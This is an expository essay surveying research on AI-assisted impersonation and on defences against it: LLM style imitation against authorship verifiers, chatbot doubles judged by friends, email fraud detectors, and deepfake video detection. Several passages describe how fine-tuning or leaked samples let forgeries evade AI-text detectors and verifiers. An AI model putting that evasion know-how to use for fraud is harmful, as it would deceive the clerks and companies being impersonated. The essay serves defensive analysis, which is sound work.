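People can fool a weak authorship test without AI. In a 2009 experiment by Brennan and Greenstadt, ordinary people read 2,500 words of Cormac McCarthy's novel *The Road* and described their day in its style. Two kinds of software attributed these descriptions to McCarthy about half the time, according to *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* (2023).

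In *Masks and Mimicry*, Alperin, Leekha and colleagues (2025) used small open models to rewrite stories by hundreds of fan-fiction authors in the style of five prolific ones, and tested the results on a neural verifier called BigBird. The success rate ranged from 11% to about 78%, depending on the author and the method. It averaged 50% for Mistral and 55% for its larger relative, Mixtral. More samples didn't reliably help. For four of the five authors, Mistral did better with three sample stories than with all the stories available.

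BigBird compared two passages of about 260 words each, whereas Zeng and Nini's verifiers for tweets had about 2,000 words of known writing and 500 of disputed writing. This may explain part of the difference, since a small baseline is a poor guide to how a person normally writes. The imitations also did not always read well. One published example contains a sentence that states twice that a character had "been expecting a little more", which a human reader would probably notice.

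The genre matters too. Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, tested six models on more than 400 people's writing and found that verifiers accepted nearly all imitations of emails and news articles but few imitations of blogs. They also tested four of the models without any samples:

| Genre | Accepted, with five samples | Accepted, with no samples |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 95–97% | 93–94% |
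| Emails | 96–97% | 85–86% |
| Reddit posts | 50–66% | 49–57% |
| Blogs | 17–21% | 8–10% |

Both this study and Zeng and Nini's used Enron emails, but their results are almost opposite. The last column suggests that topic explains the difference. A model with no samples can't know how an Enron employee writes, but its emails still passed about 85% of the time. Each prompt summarized a real email, and the verifier compared the model's version with that same email, so it was probably responding largely to the topic. Zeng and Nini used source texts unrelated to the target and hid the topic from three of their six verifiers.

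The 96% figure is therefore weak evidence of how well the models imitated style. It is still a warning to companies, because a forger who has read a supplier's mailbox may know what the director is working on. Hiding the topic reduces this risk but also removes clues that help identify the real author.

Both studies suggest that informal writing is harder to imitate than formal writing. Zeng and Nini's verifiers rejected imitation tweets most confidently and imitation Enron emails least confidently. Business emails follow conventions that many people share, while informal posts leave more room for odd punctuation, slang and private jokes. This puts the clerk at a disadvantage, because most of the messages the clerk receives are business emails.

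Leaked samples can also help a forger evade generic AI detectors. GPTZero misclassified about 2% of the emails by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash as human writing when the model had no samples, and 54% when it had five. Wang, Tripto and colleagues also varied the number of samples from two to ten, which made little difference to any of their measures.

### Models trained on one person's writing

All of these results come from prompting, except for one of Alperin and colleagues' methods. Prompting gives a model instructions and samples to read, while fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on chosen texts. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon bought the complete works of 30 living authors and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's books. The median cost per author was $81, including generating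 100,000 words.

Fine-tuning almost completely defeated generic detectors. Pangram flagged 97% of the passages from prompted models but only 3% of those from fine-tuned models, and GPTZero's rate fell from 91% to zero. Neither flagged any human writing at the cutoff the researchers used. The fine-tuned models' passages shared little wording with the originals, so copying doesn't seem to explain the result. Readers trained in creative writing usually found these passages closer to the author's style than imitations by expert human writers.

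The study did not test whether these passages would pass authorship verification against the author's baseline. Pangram and GPTZero had no record of the author's writing. Readers saw a real passage but only chose which of two imitations was closer to it, and the closer one could still have been a poor match. A verification test would have used a method such as LambdaG or LUAR to check whether each imitation fell within the normal range of the author's other writing.

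The outcome of such a test matters for personal baselines. If LUAR rejected the prompted imitations mainly because they looked machine-made, fine-tuning may well defeat it too. If it detected something particular to each person, it might keep working after generic detectors had failed, which would give personal baselines a large edge.

No published experiment seems to have tested fine-tuned imitations from a large, recent model against a forensic verifier. Alperin and colleagues came close, but the one method of theirs that used fine-tuning relied on GPT-2, a very old and small model. That method's success rate ranged from 11% to 77% across the five authors, so fine-tuning can fool at least one verifier some of the time.

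In *Small Is Enough*, Chakravorty (2026) fine-tuned four small models on one scientist's papers to turn AI-edited paragraphs back into the scientist's own style, with more ambiguous results. A classifier gave the restored paragraphs an average probability of 0.51 to 0.53 of being the scientist's writing, so it was undecided. Sentence length, punctuation and similar measures hardly moved towards the scientist's profile, and the largest model did no better than the smallest. However, the study covered only one scientist, and some of the papers had co-authors. The classifier had also learned only to tell the scientist's paragraphs from AI rewrites of them, whereas a forensic verifier has to tell the scientist from other people.

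Fine-tuning brings back the problem of copying, because a model may memorise passages it was trained on. A search for repeated text could catch this, but better training methods may avoid it. *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes a technique that identifies the parts of a model's internal activity that mainly reflect content, and suppresses them while the model learns an author's style. The paper reports a closer match in style with less memorised text. The same technique outperformed earlier authorship identification methods by up to 29%, so defenders can benefit from it too.

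### Genuine authors who use AI

A verifier may also reject the real director for using AI to write. This form of drift can be sudden, since a director who starts using an AI assistant may no longer match three years of stored email the next day.

Alperin and colleagues tested something similar, although they were studying people who want to hide their identity. They took pairs of texts that BigBird had correctly attributed to the same author and used AI to paraphrase one text in each pair. BigBird then rejected up to 83% of the fan-fiction pairs and 92% of the celebrity-tweet pairs. Some of the paraphrases came from prompts for strategic changes. When the prompt was a plain request to paraphrase, which is closer to what an innocent user might do, BigBird still rejected 23% of the fan-fiction pairs and 90% of the tweet pairs.

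Lighter use of AI may interfere less with authorship tests. In the fan-fiction test, BigBird's performance began to drop only when AI had paraphrased about 50–60% of a text. A director might therefore still pass an authorship test after asking an assistant to fix a sentence or two, but might not after letting it rewrite every email.

Generic detectors don't solve this problem, because they can't reliably distinguish human text polished by AI from machine-written text. Pangram and GPTZero caught 98.3% and 95.8% of fully AI-generated peer reviews, according to *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026). But all the detectors tested struggled with human-written reviews polished by AI. Translation by a language model also caused false alarms, but grammar-checker edits like Grammarly's did not.

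Adding the director's AI-assisted emails to the baseline may stop the false alarms but make forgery easier. In Sawant's experiment, posts that Qwen wrote in imitation of different bloggers had an average similarity of 0.858, higher than the 0.756 for genuine posts by a single blogger. If the director's baseline consists largely of text from an AI assistant, anyone who uses the same assistant may match it fairly well without seeing any leaked emails. Qwen's posts were entirely machine-written, so the effect should be weaker when the director writes a draft and the assistant only edits it.

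*Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), a review of the field, recommends treating AI involvement as a competing explanation when someone disputes who wrote a text. For the clerk's email, the company would estimate how likely the score is if the director wrote it alone, if the director used AI, and if a forger wrote it. An old baseline helps with the case where the director wrote alone, but the company needs examples of the director's AI-assisted writing to assess the case where the director used AI. If the forger uses the same assistant, style alone may not be enough to distinguish the forger's email from one the director wrote with AI.

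## Chat impersonation judged by people who know the target

If the clerk can't tell from an email's style whether the director wrote it, they can reply with a question. A conversation gives the clerk more to judge than a single message, and what they remember about the director serves as a baseline. In studies of chat impersonation, people who know the target act as personal detectors and strangers act as generic ones.

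### Three-minute chats

In *IMPersona*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) asked 114 people to chat for three minutes with either someone they knew or a language model imitating that person, and then to say which it was. The models imitated 12 people. Some chats started from a general topic, such as whether a hot dog is a sandwich, and others from a personal one, such as a favourite trip with friends.

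The researchers gave three commercial models a prompt that included a sample chat of 15 to 38 messages. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on an average of about 13,000 replies from the target's message history. Most versions had a memory system that summarised old messages and looked up facts relevant to the chat. The scores in the table run from 1 (definitely AI) to 7 (definitely human).

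| Chat partner | Judged human | Score, general topics | Score, personal topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| The real person | 70.5% | 4.39 | 5.05 |
| Llama, full history, memory | 44.4% | 3.19 | 4.17 |
| Llama, full history, no memory | 42.1% | 3.48 | 3.50 |
| Llama, 4,000 replies, memory | 35.1% | 2.81 | 4.11 |
| Llama, 500 replies, memory | 25.4% | 3.08 | 2.53 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted, memory | 25.0% | 2.79 | 3.06 |
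| o1, prompted, memory | 12.5% | 1.77 | 2.41 |
| GPT-4o, prompted, memory | 5.4% | 2.33 | 1.82 |

The computing for this kind of imitation cost less than $5. With just 500 training replies, the small model did as well as Claude, the best of the prompted models. But that version also had the memory system, and Shi and colleagues gave all the models comparable access to personal information, so a thief with only 500 messages would probably do worse.

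The same small model passed much more often when it learned from more of the target's messages, which is good evidence that limiting leaks helps. The choice of model also mattered, since the three prompted models had similar material but their pass rates ranged from 5% to 25%.

Without memory, the fully trained Llama fell furthest short of the real person on personal topics. Adding memory seems to have shifted the larger shortfall to general topics, partly because the model sometimes forced remembered details into the conversation. These averages are uncertain by about 0.3 either way, though, and the overall pass rate barely changed.

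The friends were poor detectors. They caught 56% of the best fakes but also mistook the real person for an AI in 29.5% of chats. One judge was surprised to hear from the model that a friend used to do photography, but still decided that the model was human.

Judges who texted the target more often were more accurate, but closeness to the target did not predict accuracy. Even friends and siblings struggled if they rarely texted each other. So a remembered baseline, like a stored one, has to come from the channel where the impersonation happens. A clerk who talks to the director in person every day may have little idea how the director writes in chat.

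### The same fakes, with and without a baseline

Shi and colleagues had no strangers judge their chats, so they couldn't measure how much knowing the target helped. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Turing Test*, compared strangers with people who knew the target, using ten years of one volunteer's private messages (72,652). The volunteer and five versions of a small open model, Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the same 60 questions, half about everyday matters and half about opinions. Judges ranked the six replies to each question by how plausibly each came from the volunteer.

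Seven of the judges had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years. They put the real reply first more often than any simulated one, and preferred it to the best simulation by a statistically significant margin (p = 0.006). Five strangers, who had only a basic profile of the volunteer, significantly preferred one of the simulations to the real replies.

This is the closest any of these studies comes to isolating the edge, since both groups saw the same fakes and only one had a real baseline. It also suggests that testing fakes on strangers could mislead a forger. The simulation that strangers preferred to the real replies looked up old messages but had no fine-tuning, and the friends ranked versions of that type lowest. Asked about big cities and small ones, the volunteer simply chose big cities. The simulation's reply favoured big cities but added that it sometimes wanted the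 quiet of a small town, which might sound thoughtful to someone who has never met the volunteer.

However, the samples are tiny. The p-values come from many rankings by a few people, so they are weak evidence of how other friends or strangers would do, and no evidence about other targets. The strangers were also a weak stand-in for a generic detector, because they were guessing what a particular person would say rather than looking for signs of AI. Software built to detect machine writing might well have caught the replies they preferred. The study therefore shows an edge over uninformed people, but not over the best detector without a baseline.

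*Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023) describes a larger, older experiment that partly supports this result. Researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett and asked people to pick his real answer from a set of five. The 25 experts on Dennett's work were right 51% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing, and 98 ordinary participants were near chance. But 302 readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts. Some familiarity with philosophy clearly helped, but deep knowledge of Dennett seems to have added little.

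### A friend as the rival forger

Before AI, the person best placed to impersonate a director in writing was probably someone who knew the director well. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) compares a language model with that kind of impersonator. In its Personal Imitation Game, a judge chats for up to ten minutes with two players who both claim to be the same person. The three discuss a set problem, such as how to get a baby elephant down from the roof of a skyscraper.

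The researchers first ran the game with ten groups of three people who knew each other well. The judge picked the right friend in 17 of 30 rounds (57%), which is indistinguishable from guessing. Judges who chose wrongly were still 72% confident on average, so a clerk's confidence may be a poor sign that the clerk is right. The judge failed every time in the closest-knit group but always succeeded in the two next closest. With so few groups this may be luck, but closeness plausibly helps the forger as well as the judge.

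The AI version imitated one of the paper's authors. It used Gemini 1.5 Pro without fine-tuning. Each prompt included 50 excerpts from ten years of the author's messages, plus an autobiography, a personality test and notes on writing style. Twenty friends who had known the author for 2 to 13 years acted as judges or rival impersonators, without knowing that an AI was involved.

When judges had to choose between the AI and a friend imitating the author, they took the AI for the author in 7 of 10 rounds. When they had to choose between the AI and the real author, they were right in 13 of 20. Neither result is distinguishable from chance. The 95% confidence interval for the second result runs from 43% to 82%, so the judges may have been unable to spot the AI or fairly good at it. The author was also answering two chats at once in those rounds, which could have made the genuine replies less typical.

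The interviews afterwards are more informative than the scores. Even when asked directly, only 6 of the 20 friends said they had suspected an AI. Those who noticed something wrong often described an exaggerated version of the author, with too many emojis and the same greeting three times in the same format. One friend had called the other player incompetent and got no reply, whereas the real author would have pushed back. Another recognised the author from a mention of New Orleans, where they had attended a bachelor party together. The AI saw the same exchange but didn't respond to it.

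### Questions a forger can't answer

Wellyanto and colleagues barred judges from asking questions like "What did I give you for your birthday last year?" because such questions would have made the game trivial. A clerk can ask them, so the game leaves out what may be the best use of a remembered baseline.

Shi and colleagues found that some questions consistently exposed the models. These were about recent events, such as the latest Super Bowl halftime show, or the other person's location and surroundings. Asking "Are you AI?" didn't work, because the models stayed in character. Questions about the news should be much less useful now that many AI systems can search the web. But a better model wouldn't help an impersonator answer a question about what the director said at lunch if nobody wrote the answer down.

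Children seem to learn quickly to use what an AI couldn't know to detect it. In *Detecting AI Impostors* (Schumacher, Rajarajan and colleagues, 2026), middle-school students at a summer camp played a chat game against GPT-4o mini doubles of themselves. On the second day, the doubles had more information about each student and wrote more like them. The students still voted correctly 86.7% of the time, up from 79.3% on the first day, although this rise could be chance (p = 0.10). The share of messages that relied on something the AI couldn't know, such as one student's question "What color's the wall?", rose from 3.0% to 15.4%.

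It is less clear that the students needed to know one another. Two researchers who read the full transcripts afterwards identified the AI players about 92% of the time on both days, without relying on a friend's memory. They had no time limit and more experience of the game, and they could see how each player had answered the students' questions. A good question can therefore produce evidence that an outsider can use too.

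Shared knowledge is a private baseline only while it stays private. If the clerk asks about the lunch by email and the director replies, the answer is now in two mailboxes, so the clerk needs a new question next time or a channel that the forger can't read. Real people also forget things, so a wrong answer is a reason to call the director, not proof of fraud.

### A forger with the whole archive

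In the studies by Shi, Guo and Wellyanto, the people being imitated handed over their private messages, and most attackers have no comparable data. Someone with only a few of the director's public posts can't look up the director's holidays or imitate how the director jokes with a particular friend. In that respect, the results probably overstate how well a typical forger would do.

They are more realistic for an attacker who has taken over a messaging account. Such a theft also exposes the victim's contacts. About 61% of the 434,085 messages in the archive that Wellyanto and colleagues used came from someone other than the author, so stealing it would leak roughly 265,000 samples of other people's writing. Archives are also becoming easier for software to reach. In August 2026 OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT read, search and send a user's Apple Messages, which might give an intruder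 another way to get at them.

Very old messages may not add much. Guo and colleagues gave their best simulation between one and ten years of message history and measured how closely its wording matched the volunteer's real replies. The match improved up to about eight years, then levelled off and declined slightly, perhaps because the oldest messages no longer reflected how the volunteer wrote.

The studies also make the forger look weaker than a current one would be. Their models all date from 2024 and made poor use of the data they had, such as by repeating a greeting three times despite having thousands of the target's messages. As with the prompted imitations of writing style, a better model could avoid such mistakes. Gupta and Ishihara recommend retesting impersonation periodically for this reason, but nobody has yet repeated one of these friend-and-stranger comparisons with a newer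 model and the same messages.

The judges had also been warned, unlike a clerk answering a routine message. Shi and colleagues told their judges about the AI, and those in the Personal Imitation Game knew that one player was an impostor.

### Would software do better?

Software can compare every message with thousands of old ones, which no friend could do, and it can measure habits that people only sense. For example, if the director uses an emoji in one message out of ten and the forger uses one in every message, a count would show the exaggeration immediately. But a detector that looks only for resemblance might give the exaggerated fake a high score, so it needs to check for too much of a habit as well as too little.

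Some evidence suggests that software can detect imitations that a reader's general impression misses. Abbas (2025), in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content*, gave two automated judges a 500-word passage and two possible continuations, one by the original author and one by a language model. One judge compared style embeddings, much as the authorship verifier LUAR does. The other, GPT-4o, read the texts and chose between the continuations.

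On podcast transcripts, the embeddings picked the real continuation every time, while GPT-4o was right only 33% of the time when it had written the fake itself and 50% when Llama had. On fiction, GPT-4o did better than the embeddings. It was right 96% of the time against its own fakes and 100% against Llama's, compared with 70% and 67% for the embeddings. Chat is probably closer to speech than to a novel, which suggests embeddings could work well on it, although the transcripts may have quirks that made the task easy.

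But chats are far shorter than these passages. In the rounds against the AI, the author whom Wellyanto and colleagues imitated sent about 12 messages per game. Messages in that study averaged eight words, so a verifier would have had fewer than 100 words to work with. Authorship tests already struggle with single blog posts twice that long. Company software also has no record of the lunch or the bachelor party unless someone mentioned it in writing, so it can't replace a colleague who was there.

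A fraud that runs for weeks would give software more text to compare and the forger more chances to contradict something. It is unknown how this would change the balance between forgers and defenders. Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, found no published study in which judges talked to an imitation of a person for weeks or months.

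## Email fraud: learning how a sender normally behaves

Short messages contain little text for an authorship test to analyze, but a company can also check an email's other details against a baseline. These include the sender's address, the recipients, the time of sending and a technical header, where each mail server on the route adds a line about where the message came from.

Such checks mainly target business email compromise, a fraud in which someone impersonates a colleague, executive or supplier to get money or confidential information. It led to 24,768 complaints and $3.05 billion in reported losses in 2025, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). That is about $123,000 per complaint, and only investment fraud cost more.

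It is unclear how much of this fraud involves AI. Only 135 of the complaints, with losses of $30 million, were labelled as involving AI. But the FBI applied that label only when the person complaining mentioned AI, as the trade publication PPC Land notes, and few victims would know whether a language model wrote an email. *PiMRef* (Liu, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) cites an industry estimate that 82.6% of phishing emails contain AI-generated text. That estimate includes much cruder fraud, because phishing covers any email that tricks people into clicking a link, revealing a password or doing something else harmful.

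The fraudster may be a stranger using a colleague's name or someone who has broken into the colleague's real account. *High Precision Detection of Business Email Compromise* (Cidon, Gavish and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of a stranger who wrote to staff at "acme.com" from "acrne.com", which looks almost the same. Another stranger put an employee's real address in the "From" line but directed replies to an Outlook account. A hijacker doesn't need these tricks because the email comes from the colleague's real account. *Semantic Superiority vs. Forensic Efficiency* (2025) describes criminals who take over suppliers' accounts and use them to send fraudulent invoices.

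### Catching a stranger

Cidon and colleagues built a detector called BEC-Guard for their employer, the security company Barracuda Networks. When a company signs up, the software goes through up to a year of the company's past email and counts how often each name has appeared with each address. If Jane Smith has always written from her work address, an email from "Jane Smith" at a Comcast address looks suspicious. The software also checks whether replies would go to a different address, and how common the name is, since the sender could be another Jane Smith.

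Unfamiliar addresses stand out because most people rarely change theirs. In one organisation with about 44,000 mailboxes, 82% of senders used a single address over three months.

If an email fails this check, the software examines its text and links. This stage uses no baseline. It compares the text with past attacks on many companies, in which words like "urgent" and "ASAP" were common. Cidon and colleagues tested both stages on 200 million emails from several hundred organisations, including 4,221 known attacks:

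| Checks used | Attacks caught | False positive rate | Alerts that were real attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender history only | 100% | 1 in 6,300 | 11.7% |
| Sender history, then text and links | 96.9% | 1 in 5.3 million | 98.2% |

These are a vendor's own figures, and the 100% partly reflects how the researchers found the attacks. They searched for emails that paired an employee's name with an address other than their work one, which is much the same as what the detector looks for. They would have counted any other kind of attack as genuine mail. In five organisations that had reported missed attacks, BEC-Guard caught 60 attacks in a month and missed at least five. Two of the five known misses impersonated people outside the company.

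A language model could weaken the second stage, the text check, by avoiding the phrases that past attackers used. BEC-Guard missed one email that asked for gift cards because no attack in its training data had done so. If the text check became useless, the company would still have the sender history, with between seven and eight false alarms for each attack caught. Many companies could tolerate that nuisance.

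A company would have to enrol nearly everyone, though. In a sample from 50 companies, chief executives accounted for only 43% of the people impersonated, and more than half of the recipients were neither executives nor in finance or human resources.

### What the forger knows about the sender

A stranger can also put the director's exact address in the "From" line. Mail systems can check whether a message came from a server that the address's owner has authorised, or carries the owner's digital signature. But Gascon, Ullrich and colleagues (2018) found such a signature on fewer than 5% of the 760,603 emails they examined from 92 mailboxes. In *Reading Between The Lines*, they therefore tried to recognise senders from the structure of their emails, ignoring the text.

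Some of the traits they used come from the sender's habits, such as which types of file they attach. Others come from the email program, which might list the header fields in an unusual order or break up attachments into lines of a particular length. Delivery leaves further traces, including the sequence of servers and their time zones. The software records each trait as 1 if the email has it and 0 if not. One version then finds the most similar old emails and assumes that the same person sent the new one. The other, a support vector machine (SVM), learns how strongly each trait points to each sender and calculates

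score for a sender = sum of that sender's weights for the traits present + a constant.

The software predicts that the email came from the sender with the highest score. If that sender doesn't match the address in the "From" line, the software flags the email.

Gascon and colleagues then varied what the forger knew while keeping the detector the same, which is the kind of experiment needed to show whether privacy helps. They simulated forgeries by taking real emails and relabelling them as the target's. For a forger who knew nothing, they used emails from unrelated people. For one who had seen mail from the target's organisation, they used emails by the target's colleagues. And for one who had the target's own mail, they used emails that the target had sent to someone else. The table shows the share of forgeries caught at a false positive rate of 0.01%:

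| What the forger has | Nearest old emails | SVM |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.9% | 92.4% |
| Mail from the sender's colleagues | 72.7% | 78.1% |
| Mail from the sender | 48.1% | 30.1% |

The drop comes entirely from the forger's access to mail. No text was involved, so a better text generator wouldn't have changed these numbers. Tolerating more false alarms barely helped against a forger who had the sender's own mail. Even at a false positive rate of 10%, the SVM caught only 33.9% of those forgeries.

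A larger baseline didn't solve the problem either, and could make it worse. With more old emails, the sender's profile covered more variation, so forgeries with a genuine structure became harder to tell from real emails. This resembles replay in the authentication game, where extra baseline samples don't help against a forger who has enough real samples.

The delivery traces were the most useful traits and the hardest to forge. A forger can add fake lines to the header before sending an email, but can't remove or alter the lines that later servers add. Copying the director's usual route would require access to the same mail servers. Still, a careful forger might do better than the simulated ones, who didn't choose which traits to imitate.

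### Phishing written by language models

*A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) reports that AI-written phishing resembles genuine email more closely than older phishing does. To see how much this matters, Liu and colleagues used a language model to write 14,672 phishing emails tailored to the public profiles of 681 researchers. A typical email invited the recipient to an academic conference. Liu and colleagues did not need to trick the model into writing these emails, because a request for an invitation is harmless until someone adds a malicious link.

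The 2025 version of their study compared several existing detectors with their own, PiMRef:

| Detector | Genuine emails flagged | AI-written phishing caught |
|---|---|---|
| SpamAssassin (rules) | 0.8% | 0.15% |
| RSpamd (rules) | 4.0% | 0.3% |
| D-Fence (trained on past phishing) | 97.2% | 0% |
| HelpHed, voting version (trained on past phishing) | 2.0% | 0% |
| HelpHed, stacking version (trained on past phishing) | 14.7% | 99.7% |
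| ChatSpamDetector (GPT-4) | 14.9% | 59.0% |
| PiMRef | 1.2% | 99.0% |

D-Fence flagged nearly all the genuine emails and none of the fakes. It had learned to rely heavily on the number of servers listed in the header, which varies for reasons unrelated to fraud. One version of HelpHed caught almost all the fakes but also flagged about one genuine email in seven.

PiMRef largely ignores style. It works out who the sender claims to be, looks up that organisation's official email domains and checks whether the message came from one of them. If it didn't, and the sender also asks the recipient to do something, PiMRef raises an alarm. If the sender claims to be a colleague, the email's domain has to match the recipient's. In a revised version of the study, published in November 2026, PiMRef caught 86.4% of the AI-written emails, with a false positive rate of 0.81%.

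PiMRef is a generic detector, with no record of how anyone normally writes or sends email. It works because a model that can write a perfect invitation can't send it from the conference's domain. This is hard to improve on with personal baselines. If a stranger claims to represent an organisation with a well-known domain, years of stored mail may add little to a simple domain lookup.

Past mail should help more when a message gives defenders nothing to look up. Liu and colleagues exclude messages like "Hi, are you available?" because they don't contain an identity that PiMRef can check. Yet about 12% of the 3,000 attacks that Cidon and colleagues sampled began by trying to start a conversation like this. If such a message arrives under Jane Smith's name from an address she has never used, BEC-Guard can use its sender history to detect it.

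A baseline could also reduce false alarms. Some of PiMRef's false alarms came from people announcing talks from their private accounts. A company that has received mail from the same person at the same private address for years has good reason to let such an email through. Reducing false alarms matters because attacks are rare. Cidon and colleagues found fewer than one in 50,000 emails. At a rate of one in 50,000, the revised PiMRef would raise about 470 false alarms for each attack it caught.

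Al Barwani, Amara Korba and Anwar (2026), in *User-Centric Phishing Detection*, tested this idea by showing language models a user's five most similar genuine emails before asking them to judge a new one. The false positive rate of one model, Llama 4 Scout, fell from 12% to 4%. But the researchers also added information about the reputation of web domains, so the old emails may not account for all of the improvement. The whole collection had only 250 genuine emails, and a 4% false positive rate is still far too high for everyday use.

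No published study seems to have tested sender histories against phishing that a current language model has tailored to the recipient. The older results still suggest what would happen, because much of a sender history has nothing to do with wording. The table gives a rough judgement of what different forgers could imitate:

| Signal | Stranger with a language model | Stranger who also has some of the director's mail | Hijacker of the director's account |
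|---|---|---|---|
| Wording and tone | Partly | Better | Better |
| Usual hours and contacts | By guessing | Partly | Yes |
| Traces of the email program | By guessing | Mostly | Yes, if using the same program |
| The director's real address, with authentication | No | No | Yes |
| Usual delivery route | No | Mostly not | Yes |
| A bank account the company has paid before | No | No | No |

Better text generation mainly affects the first row. It may help a forger guess some of the director's habits, but it doesn't provide a password or control of a mail server. An edge based on signals that depend on such access should therefore last as long as the forger's access stays the same. But AI could also help criminals break into accounts, which would remove that edge.

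### Inside a hijacked mailbox

When a fraudster writes from the director's own account, the address is genuine and the authentication checks pass, so PiMRef has no mismatch to find. Liu and colleagues accept that detecting this kind of fraud requires other evidence, such as unusual behaviour by the sender. BEC-Guard doesn't cover this kind of fraud either, though Barracuda says that other parts of its product do.

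*That Ain't You* (Stringhini and Thonnard, 2014) presents IdentityMailer, a detector that checks each email against a profile of the user's habits before the email leaves the company. The profile covers writing style, the hour and day of sending, the websites the user links to, and the people the user writes to or copies in. To build it, the software compares the user's old emails with other people's and gives most weight to habits that set the user apart. For example, never writing on Sundays counts for little if nobody else at the company writes on Sundays either.

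If an email doesn't fit the profile, the software asks the sender for a code sent to their phone. A false alarm then delays the real director by a few seconds, so the company can tolerate far more false alarms than if the software blocked the email.

Stringhini and Thonnard tested the system on 126,075 emails from 148 Enron employees. With 1,000 stored emails, it caught about 90% of messages by other people but challenged the real user once in every 12 emails. With 8,000, it caught 96% and challenged the user once in every 58. Someone who sends 33 emails a day would go from almost three challenges a day to roughly one every two days.

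Using style alone, the software had a false positive rate of 22% with 1,000 stored emails, compared with about 8% for the full profile. Half of the Enron emails had fewer than 100 words, so the software often had little text to analyze.

The hijacker can read the director's sent mail and copy these habits. To simulate this, Stringhini and Thonnard took 546 targeted phishing emails that had slipped past a security company's defences and altered them to suit each Enron user. In the strongest attack, the emails went to the user's most frequent contact at the user's busiest time, and contained the user's 20 most common words at their usual rate. For a user with 1,000 stored emails, detection fell from about 90% to 82%. For 65 of the 148 users, the imitation made the attack easier to detect.

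Imitating the director's habits could backfire because the hijacker can see from the director's mailbox what the director does often, but not which of those habits are unusual in the company. The other employees' mail therefore remains a private baseline even after the director's has leaked. Stringhini and Thonnard acknowledge that defenders lose this advantage if the hijacker takes over enough other accounts.

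Their result probably overstates how well the detector would work today. Inserting 20 common words is a crude imitation, and a language model could draw on the whole sent folder. It has also been trained on a lot of other business email, so it might be able to pick out which of the director's habits are distinctive. The choice of recipient is harder to disguise, because a thief who wants money has to write to someone who can pay. But if the director often emails the clerk, that choice will look normal too.

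More context may also change the kind of fraud that attackers attempt. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks* (2026) simulated phishing within email networks. AI attackers with information from several points in the network favoured posing as authority figures or business contacts. They relied less on emails meant only to gather information, presumably because they already had it.

A company can look for evidence outside the emails. Cidon and colleagues suggest watching for logins from unusual places and for new mailbox rules, such as one that deletes outgoing messages so the account's owner won't notice them. But a thief who works from the director's own infected computer, or with a stolen copy of the director's browser profile, may not trigger a login warning.

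The company is in a weaker position if the hijacked account belongs to a supplier. It can't monitor the supplier's logins, and its baseline includes only the emails the supplier has sent it. The thief may find all of these in the supplier's sent folder, along with the invoices and payment due dates. The thief can then send a fraudulent invoice on the expected day, for the expected amount, as a reply in a real conversation.

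But the thief still needs the money to go to a different bank account. Suppliers sometimes change banks, so new payment details aren't proof of fraud. But these changes are rare enough that the clerk can call the supplier every time, using a phone number the company had on file before the email arrived.

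## Fake video of a known person

A clerk who doubts an email might ask the director to join a video call, but software can forge the director's face, and people often don't notice. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) showed volunteers silent five-second clips of people speaking. The volunteers recognised only 52.6% of the clips from recent video generators as fake, and wrongly called 24% of the real clips fake. They didn't know the people in the clips, so a clerk who knows the director might do better, and detection software with genuine footage of the director might do better still.

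### Ways to forge a face

A face swap replaces the face in an existing video with someone else's. A fraudster can film an actor and give the actor the director's face, but the expressions and head movements are still the actor's. Reenactment starts with a genuine photo or video of the director and makes the face copy an actor's movements. Lip-sync alters only the mouth in a genuine video of the director to match new speech, perhaps in a cloned voice. Newer generators can produce a whole video from a written description, sometimes with a photo as the first frame.

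| Forgery | What is really the director's | What comes from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Face swap onto an actor | The look of the face, if the copy is good | Movements, head and body |
| Reenactment | Appearance | Movements |
| Lip-sync | Appearance, head movements and setting | Mouth movements and speech |
| Fully generated video | At most a starting photo | Everything else |

Some generic detectors learn the traces of forgery from large collections of labelled fakes, while others check for a particular fault, such as unnatural blinking or signs of splicing around the face. Norman and Farid (2025), in *Detecting Deepfake Talking Heads from Facial Biometric Anomalies*, point out that detectors trained on labelled fakes often fail on unfamiliar ones, and that new generators may no longer produce the faults that the other detectors check for. A personal detector avoids both problems if it can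 detect that the face or the movements aren't the director's.

### From one leader's mannerisms to anyone's face

Agarwal, Farid and colleagues (2019), in *Protecting World Leaders Against Deep Fakes*, modelled how individual politicians move while they speak. Their software measures head rotation and 16 facial movements, such as a wrinkled nose or lowered eyebrow, according to The Daily Beast's *Political hoaxers beware these scientists have declared war on your deepfakes*. The software then works out which movements tend to go together. Farid told CNN (2019) that Barack Obama frowns and tends to tilt his head down when he gives bad news, and tilts it up for good news. An actor given Obama's face in a fake video might well not do this.

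The method has to learn each person separately from hours of footage. *Protecting President Zelenskyy against Deep Fakes* (2022) acknowledges that this may be practical for a few world leaders but not for most people. The published version of that work, *Protecting world leaders against deep fakes using facial, gestural, and vocal mannerisms*, still needed several hours of authentic video. Mannerisms also depend on the setting, since a leader may be more formal in a public address than in an unscripted interview.

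Lip-sync forgeries, which change only the mouth, were a more basic problem. *Watch Those Words* (2021) reports that the early person-specific methods were ineffective against them, because the head movements really are the politician's. The paper proposes checking a person's movements against the words they are saying. If a forger takes a clip of the director gravely announcing a loss and dubs in news of a record profit, the grave expression no longer fits the words.

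ID-Reveal (Cozzolino et al., 2021) removed the need to train a separate model for each person. It learned from real videos of several thousand people how to tell one person's face and movements from another's. To protect someone new, it needs only genuine videos of that person for comparison.

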